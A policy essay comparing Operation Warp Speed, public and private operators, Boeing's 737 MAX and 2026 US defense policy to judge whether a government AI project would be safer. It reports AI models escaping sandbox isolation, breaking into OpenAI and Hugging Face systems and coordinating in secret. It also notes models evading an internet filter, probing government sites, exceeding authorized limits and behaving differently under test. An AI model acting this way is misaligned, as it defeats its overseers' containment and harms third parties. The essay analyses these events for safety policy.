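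The two-month rule was a compromise. Applications for a full license typically include six months of follow-up, but the FDA told GAO that most side effects appear within about six weeks.

The trials were also large. Roll Call reported that Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer expanded its trial from 30,000 to 44,000. Boards of outside experts could see which volunteers had received the vaccine and could recommend a halt. AstraZeneca paused its trial in September after a volunteer's unexplained illness and did not restart the American part until late October. Janssen paused its own trial in October for a similar reason.

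The original goal in HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Manufacturing problems explain much of the shortfall, but HHS had already softened the goal to having "initial doses" available by January.

### The dispute over two months

The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September 2020. By then, its requirement of two months of follow-up would clearly push any authorization past the November 3 election. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, said the White House would not approve the guidance because of that requirement, according to The Hill's *House panel details Trump pressure on FDA for discredited COVID treatment, vaccines*. On September 23, President Trump called the guidance "a political move".

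On October 6 the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. Stephen Hahn, the agency's head, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he had informed the White House but not asked its permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance had approval.

PBS NewsHour's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) notes that this account comes largely from Hahn and that Democrats led the panel. Two unnamed officials said at the time that the White House had reviewed the guidance as usual and not blocked it, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020).

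The vaccine makers had little reason to help the White House weaken the rule. On September 8 the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, had pledged to seek authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge committed them to trials that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, though it did not mention two months. The companies also needed people to take their vaccines, and in Pew Research Center polls the share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

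The FDA had already told companies what data it wanted, so delaying the formal document did not change what they had to submit. Its scientists defended the standard in public. Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine officials at the agency, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence would depend on the rigor of the criteria, including the length of follow-up.

Pfizer announced its results on November 9, applied on November 20 after reaching the two-month median follow-up, and received authorization on December 11. Waiting delayed vaccinations, and more than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 that November. But doses were still scarce, so an earlier authorization would have protected relatively few people at first.

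The FDA was not fully independent of Warp Speed. It is part of HHS, whose secretary co-chaired the program's board with the defense secretary. The HHS secretary also delegates to the FDA's head the power to issue emergency authorizations.

The FDA did not always resist pressure so well. In March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, on weak evidence, and it withdrew the authorization in June. In August it authorized blood plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention began, and Hahn later apologized for misstating the benefit. The FDA had no fixed minimum efficacy for treatments, as it did for vaccines, and GAO criticized it for not always publishing its reviews. By contrast, the vaccine makers had published their trial plans in September, and a public panel was going to discuss the results, so everyone would have noticed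 a lower standard.

### Sputnik V

Russia's health ministry registered its vaccine, Sputnik V, on August 11, 2020, after trials with 76 people and before the large trial began. A state institute under the same ministry had developed the vaccine. Its name referred to the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched ahead of the United States in 1957.

The vaccine seems to have worked. In February 2021 its developers reported an efficacy of 91.6 percent, although outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers and could not get the underlying data. But officials had registered it on the basis of tests in 76 volunteers, too few to show that it worked.

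Early registration also gained Russia little time. Moscow opened its vaccination clinics to high-risk workers on December 5, nine days before the American campaign began. By July 2021 fewer than one in five Russians had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans. Many Russians already distrusted official medicine, so the early registration was probably only part of the reason for the gap.

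### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford, who was running for election, announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuits.

Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the feared pandemic never came. In December officials suspended the campaign after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

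The government had tested this vaccine on several thousand people, so skipped trials do not explain what went wrong. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the health secretary in 1978, criticized officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The government could have stored the doses until the flu spread. Warp Speed separated these decisions by buying doses early and leaving the FDA to decide later whether anyone should receive them.

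### Harms too rare for a trial

No trial of practical size would have revealed the swine flu vaccine's effect on nerves. If a trial finds no cases of some harm, the formula used earlier for nuclear accidents gives the highest risk that is still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence:

| People vaccinated | Risk that zero cases cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 76 (Sputnik V before registration) | 1 in 26 |
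| 3,000 (usual minimum for a US license) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 22,000 (half of Pfizer's trial) | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

The Covid-19 vaccines had rare harms too. By January 2021, American doctors had reported about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The trials had excluded people with a history of such reactions to vaccines. Heart inflammation later turned up in about one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after their second Pfizer dose, and most recovered quickly.

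Janssen's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly three people per million. One vaccinated volunteer in its trial had a similar clot, which led to the October pause, but doctors could not tell from one case whether the vaccine had caused it. In April 2021, after six cases in nearly seven million doses, health officials recommended a nationwide pause that lasted ten days. They could act early because doctors were reporting side effects to a national system. A larger trial might have delayed the vaccine for months and still missed clots this rare.

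### What carries over to AI

Warp Speed put soldiers in charge of contracts and deliveries but left a civilian agency to judge safety. A government AI project could copy that division of labor, though three of the things that made it work are missing or weak in AI.

Operation Warp Speed had a regulator outside the program. A vaccine company has to prove its product is safe before selling it, whereas the engineers who worried about Challenger had to prove that the shuttle was not ready. American AI developers don't need a license to release a model, and government reviews before release are voluntary, though some people have proposed official AI examiners.

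AI also lacks an agreed test of success. The FDA could set a minimum efficacy before the trials because everyone knew what a vaccine was for and how to count who fell ill. Nobody has a comparable measure of alignment, and developers largely write their own safety thresholds. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem vaccine trials don't have. Officials could pause Janssen's vaccine after six cases of blood clots, but the first serious failure of a very capable AI system might itself be a catastrophe.

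The third is the developer's need for public trust. Pfizer could not make anyone take its vaccine, so it had a commercial reason to want a strict regulator. AI companies feel some of this pressure, but a classified project would feel much less, because its users would be under orders and the public might not know the system existed.

Paying in advance for work that may fail is also less safe in AI, because a trained model can be dangerous even before release, while an untested vaccine does no harm in a freezer. A government in a hurry could still build data centers early, hire testers before it needs them and fund several approaches to alignment at once, since it would lose mostly money if some of that work proved useless.

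## State operators and private firms compared

Operation Warp Speed left vaccine development to private companies and evaluation to a civilian agency. A centralized AI project would replace private AI companies, so it would improve safety only if it were more careful than they are. Researchers have directly compared state and private operators in a few industries where both must follow the same rules. These studies help show how ownership and commercial pressure affect compliance when a regulator is watching, although none of the industries resembles frontier AI.

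### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public agencies and private firms obeyed two American environmental laws. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They estimated the effect of public ownership after controlling for the state, the year, the facility's size, its earlier violations, and the income and makeup of the surrounding county.

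Public facilities broke the rules more often:

- Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely to be out of compliance in a given year, and about 20 percent more likely to be "high-priority violators", a category for serious and often persistent failures.
- Public water utilities had about 14 percent more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29 percent more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples or report results on time.

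The differences are smaller than they sound. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in an average year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The gap in monitoring matters most for AI, because managers control whether staff carry out and report tests but only partly control the quality of a river.

Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the rules than a private one. They seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could be due to chance.

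Konisky and Teodoro attribute both results to politics. The manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment, while a company can usually pass the cost on to its customers. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and a threat to close the agency isn't credible. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Agencies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

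This is evidence that state control weakens outside checks even without secrecy or war. But most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. Public hospitals may also have poorer patients and less money, which the county figures capture only roughly. The difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included every kind of large polluter. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded from an earlier study of water utilities that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read those results as broadly consistent with their own.

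Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatization could help, but so could stronger incentives and more assistance for public agencies.

### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

From the late 1990s, American utilities transferred about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014) studied how this affected safety in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. Investors owned the reactors before and after the transfers, so this was not a privatization, but the commercial pressure changed. State commissions had set prices that let the utilities recover their costs, whereas the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped.

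Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the change at the reactors that changed hands with the change at those that did not, so that improvements across the whole industry would not count as an effect of the sales. The dissertation version, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors and gives these estimates:

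| | Change after sale | 95% range | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

The ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors, all include zero, so the overall improvement could be due to chance. The last column adjusts for the reactors running more of the time after the sales, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong. On that measure, the falls in shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the fall in fires is not.

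In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. They found much smaller effects, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give little reason to think competition made the reactors less safe, but they do not establish that it made them safer.

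Competition may have done no harm because carelessness was expensive, since an accident could stop a reactor from earning money and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order it to close. Hausman warns that this reasoning applies only to faults that threaten production or that inspectors can see. She could not measure the chance of a meltdown, and federal law limits what an owner would have to pay for one. These incentives are weaker for an AI company, which can often keep selling a model with a hidden flaw and does not need a license that an American agency could revoke.

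How a government organizes its operators may matter as much as who owns them. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states that kept ownership of their coal plants but moved them into separately managed state companies, after which unplanned outages fell by 25 percent. Outages measure reliability rather than safety, but the result suggests that a state can get some of the benefits people expect from private ownership by giving its managers clear responsibilities.

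### Boeing's deadline

The reactor owners earned more by running steadily, but a manufacturer may earn more by releasing a new product before its competitors do. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 jet. The next year, when American Airlines was about to place a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided to put bigger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new aircraft.

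The engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Engineers later made MCAS more powerful and let it act on data from a single sensor. Boeing also got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

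In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the crew could not keep it up. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, although its analysts estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

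A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under intense pressure to catch up with Airbus. The program's managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, much as NASA's managers had one on their screens before the loss of Columbia. The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

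Boeing shortened its safety work to compete with a rival, and the FAA failed to stop it. This supports the view that firms race too, even with no enemy to defeat. But the correction came from outside Boeing and the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed before the United States did. The 737 MAX then stayed out of service for 20 months while regulators reviewed the design. Foreign regulators could act because the aircraft flew in their airspace and their airlines had bought it. They would have no such power over an AI system that another country's intelligence agency used in secret.

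### The Hugging Face breach

AI companies have had serious failures of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on its own computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, running with reduced safeguards.

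METR, an independent research group, reported in August that about 1,200 copies of the models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the copies apart. About 700 of the copies joined the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

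OpenAI found that, before the Hugging Face breach, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behavior had emerged in May, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, and the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. This resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, since in both cases staff saw repeated departures from a standard and the work continued. The public evidence does not show that a deadline was to blame, though a company in less of a hurry might have stopped to investigate in May.

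OpenAI was fairly open afterward. It disclosed its role on July 21 and published a 37-page technical report five weeks later. It also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behavior, but limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore did not cover the weeks when the warnings had appeared.

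The five-week delay was far shorter than the almost 30 years for which the Soviet government hid the Nedelin disaster, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack quiet because Hugging Face had already announced it on July 16. Disclosure depended on a victim outside the company's control, as it did on the customer who found live anthrax in a shipment from Dugway.

### Promises and pauses

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped this pledge when it took effect on February 24, 2026, five months before the breach. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

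This is the most direct evidence that competition reduces restraint at AI companies, because the new condition refers to competitors. It also fits the racing model, in which a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A takeover that merged the American companies would remove Anthropic's domestic rivals, but a national project could adopt the same rule toward China and would then race whenever its lead looked small.

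Companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28.

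OpenAI also accepted new monitoring that continually adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay.

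Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, so it was still willing to pause after giving up the pledge.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 a model in training had got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The company halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On September 28 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

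Commercial competition does not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were still releasing theirs. But a model that exceeds its authority is also hard to sell and could bring lawsuits, so the decision may be weak evidence of how the company would treat a danger that customers could not see. Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue.

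Canceling a release also doesn't remove the danger from a model used inside the company, where the Hugging Face breach began. OpenAI has sometimes restricted internal use too. It reports that staff noticed unwanted behavior, missed by the company's tests, in an unreleased model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The response was encouraging, but it depended on the company already limiting and monitoring the model's use.

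### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working under it much as defense contractors do. He thinks startups cannot protect their research from Chinese spies, and that no private executive should command technology with such military power. He also wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can spend some months of its lead on safety. But Forethought warned that a project created to win might not use its lead that way.

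Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in 2025. The report concentrates on theft and sabotage, and warns that existing data centers and laboratories could not withstand a determined foreign state. It also raises concerns about losing control of the AI and about the power a superintelligence project would give whoever ran it.

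The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for involving security agencies in one respect. Containing a model requires isolated networks, close monitoring and limits on access, as does protecting against spies, and intelligence agencies have long experience with all three. But they could contribute that expertise without owning the companies, by setting containment standards and attacking the companies' test environments to find weak points.

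Some of the support for state development comes from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that a government project might have been a better way to build AGI. He knows the competitive pressure well because he runs one of the leading companies, but he gave up nothing by saying this and did not commit OpenAI to any action.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public control for different reasons. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies (Cato Institute, 2026). The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. This would give civilians a say in AI development without classifying it, although the companies would still compete with each other.

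### The case against

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, rejects all of these arrangements. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* makes four objections:

- Officials would choose which ideas and firms succeed, and innovation would slow.
- Companies would compete for political favor instead of customers.
- The United States would lose the private investment and variety that put it ahead.
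- Officials could use their control over AI models to restrict speech.

None of these is about accidents. R Street even expects nationalization to bring extensive reviews, licensing and compliance rules, and counts this as a disadvantage. Critics who worry about wartime haste fear that a government project would have too few reviews. Both could be right, because a project might take months to buy equipment and still skip a test when the president wanted a result.

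R Street's concern about politics is more relevant to safety. R Street reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with the same power over an AI company could use it to demand a dangerous release as well as to delay one.

The government may soon own part of OpenAI as well. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* says the administration is moving to acquire 5 percent of the company. A stop-work order could then reduce the value of the government's shares. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators are already more lenient with facilities that governments own, and a financial interest would give them another reason to be lenient.

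### Whether safeguards would survive urgency

Supporters of a centralized project could answer that its founders should build safety into it from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for this purpose. They include the reporting rules, dissent channel and expert board that appeared earlier, along with:

- pause protocols, under which either technical staff or leaders could stop work in an emergency, and teams would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage;
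- internal auditors, and a separate team that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint;
- a division that would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model;
- research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into chips;
- limits, approved by the board, on how far AI systems could take over and speed up the project's own research.

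Officials in a hurry would probably keep the parts of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal that help them move quickly. One is a channel for urgent warnings modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The proposed division that watches rivals would also be popular, but steady news of Chinese progress could make everyone more impatient.

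Research on how to verify an agreement requires money more than time, so a well-funded project could afford it, as Operation Warp Speed could afford extra factories. The project's leaders might lose interest in this research, though, if they expected to win without an agreement.

The pause protocols and the board are more vulnerable because they are useful only when they cause delay. NASA waived its O-ring constraint six times, while the FDA, which was outside Warp Speed, kept its two-month rule. Without an agreed measure of alignment, AI leaders would also find it easier to argue that a model had not really failed.

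An independent board could still make a large difference. Suppose models fail six checkpoints over the life of the project, and each time there is a 20 percent chance that the leaders waive the result. The chance of at least one waiver is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. If a board must also agree, and independently does so 20 percent of the time, the chance of a waiver falls to 4 percent at each checkpoint and about 22 percent across all six. The benefit would be much smaller if its members had read the same alarming reports about China and felt the same urgency as the leaders.

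Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to remain free to abandon rapid AGI development if they find that they cannot do it safely. That option would be hard to reconcile with the congressional commission's proposal for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Officials who stopped such a program would have to admit that it could not do what Congress had created it to do.

Congress could protect the board by giving its members long, fixed terms, like the one served by the admiral who directs Naval Reactors. It could give the same board power over training at private companies, without a government takeover.

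## How US defense and intelligence bodies treat AI safety

The United States has no centralized AI project, but in 2026 its security officials issued orders and proposals that show how they weigh safety against speed. In its main order, the Pentagon tells everyone to hurry, while intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have begun to review companies' models before release and ask for reports of accidents. A likely reason for the difference is that the Pentagon wants AI models as tools, while the other agencies have to protect networks that the models could attack. The belief that the country is in a race can't explain it, because officials in both groups hold that belief.

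### The Pentagon's order to hurry

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Defense Department's AI strategy in a January 9 memo issued under the administration's name for the department, the Department of War (2026). In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which officials also use to mean agreement between offices, but in a memo about AI models he more likely meant how closely a system does what people intend.

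Hegseth's judgment may be right for some uses of AI and wrong for others. If another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile when a failure would do more than 100 times as much harm as the delay. An attack on the wrong building might do that much harm, but a garbled meeting summary would not. Hegseth made the judgment in advance for all seven of the memo's "pace-setting projects", which include both kinds of work. One project, GenAI.mil, gives AI models to the department's three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

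He also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The developer will have finished its own release tests by then, and a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But those tests were not about military work, so the department has a month to find out how the model behaves in military use.

A month may be too short for testers to find rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses and testers try 5,000 tasks, they have a 39 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If three million people then used the model once a day, the fault would appear about 300 times on the first day. Hegseth prefers learning from use in this way, which he calls "continuous field experimentation". It reveals faults quickly and does little damage if people are drafting letters.

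### Who can waive a test

In his memo, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. He orders the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that month that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

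Some of these barriers are probably worth removing. An official must authorize software before it can run on a military network, and one office may repeat a review that another has just completed. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's approvals, which could save months without removing a useful test.

Michael's roles conflict. He receives monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects are moving, so he both judges projects by their speed and controls the board that can excuse them from tests. The Navy's submarine program separates these jobs, so the manager responsible for the schedule cannot waive a safety requirement.

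The board cannot waive the law on weapons testing. In 1983 Congress created an independent director of operational testing, partly because the armed services had been judging their own weapons. A major weapon program cannot go into full production until it has completed realistic tests and the director has reported on them. But a contract for a commercial AI model is often too small to count as a major program, so the law may not require these tests.

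In May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's staff from 94 to 46, saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Seven months later he told the department's AI programs to speed up.

The memo does little for the other parts of safety practice. Hegseth ordered measurements of speed, usage and effect on missions, but did not require a count of accidents or reports of failures to anyone outside the chain of command. He wants users' feedback "within days not years", which would help developers fix common faults, but he gave no protection to people who object. The memo also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, as happened before the Challenger launch. An official who denies a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and officials are to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war.

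Older safety policies remain, though in a weaker position. One of the five AI principles the department adopted in 2020 calls for the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth did not repeal that principle, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. A 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but it lets the deputy secretary waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

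### Buying AI and building it

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that a perceived race could lead states to cut corners. Each side would expect the other to field its systems first, so both would field theirs too early, and neither would gain an advantage. Hegseth's memo fits the start of that prediction, because he calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and then lists testing as an obstacle.

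The department does not regularly publish a count of failures in its AI systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether failures became more common after January. Programs may have ignored the 30-day deadline or met it without cutting any tests. Although the memo is strong evidence of what the department's leaders want, it does little to show how many accidents have resulted.

It also concerns the use of AI far more than its development. The Pentagon buys frontier models that companies have already trained, so a hasty decision mainly endangers the people who rely on the model or come under attack because of it. In a centralized project, the same officials might decide when to start a training run or whether a model was safe to use inside the laboratory. Nobody knows whether they would be more careful then, but a department that measures programs by "deployment velocity" would have to change its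 habits considerably.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his memo, Hegseth also told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. AI companies' usage policies normally forbid certain uses of their models. Under the new clause, the law would be the only limit on military use.

Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pentagon officials said they did not plan to do either, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

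In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington left a separate version of the label in force in April.

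The restriction on weapons was partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The department refused to let a supplier set that limit. It had a reasonable point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic, and Congress could write such limits into law. But the president and Hegseth punished the company for keeping its limits, which could discourage other suppliers from raising similar doubts.

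By May the White House was considering ways for agencies to get around the restriction and use Mythos, Anthropic's advanced hacking-capable model, according to an Axios story cited in Gökmen's *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (2026). That month the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. The dispute was still going on in October, according to DefenseScoop reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

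### Secret reviews before release

The June executive order, which lets companies give the government early access to their models, is the best evidence that security agencies can add to safety practice. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the order's tests cover hacking ability, including automated attacks. They do not directly test alignment, so an unreliable model with modest hacking skills could go unreviewed even though a very obedient one could qualify for review.

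Some details of the classified review leaked to Axios. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) relays Axios's report that the review covers closed models, which companies run on their own computers, but exempts open models, which anyone can download. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model after people have copied it.

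According to the same account, company employees are allowed only limited use of a new model during the 30-day review. If so, the review may reduce the danger from models running inside a company, which release rules usually miss. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI.

Critics object to the secrecy more than to the review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review models that could be used for attacks, but wants officials to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules for encryption long did this by stating which key lengths needed a license, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A company could then tell whether the rules applied to it, and outsiders could see whether officials had changed the rules for a favored firm.

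A columnist for Semafor thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, he describes the review mainly as a way to give the government a head start in cyberattack and defense. If he is right, officials could have good reasons for secrecy, but they would learn more from the review about a model's military value than about its safety.

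De Mooy also writes that, while officials were still writing the rules, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before opening it more widely. Officials therefore did hold back leading American companies during a race, though nobody can predict whether they would do so again if a Chinese company were about to overtake its American rivals.

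The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Defense One's summary of Tucker (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing" while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. A company that depends on government contracts may accept a strict review, but it is less likely to publicly criticize a bad one.

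Security agencies are gaining a role in AI safety testing while the main civilian tester struggles. The Commerce Department's testing center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. In May the administration was considering having the Pentagon evaluate the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Gökmen. In Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, soldiers handled deliveries while a civilian regulator judged the vaccines.

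Secrecy can be useful when a discovery would help attackers. On December 2, the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had told them of findings that weaken some current encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies and companies examined the problem together and saw no immediate, widespread threat. They did not name the vulnerable systems, which is sensible if engineers are still repairing them. The public at least knows that a problem exists.

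### The Super Intelligence Force and accident reports

On October 4, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Michael therefore helps recommend how the government should oversee AI while his Pentagon office runs the board that can waive tests.

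The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to deliver its recommendations. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. "The risk of not being first is high," he said when his appointment became public, and he argued that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. His view is close to Hegseth's, but he also compares AI to aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety together (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

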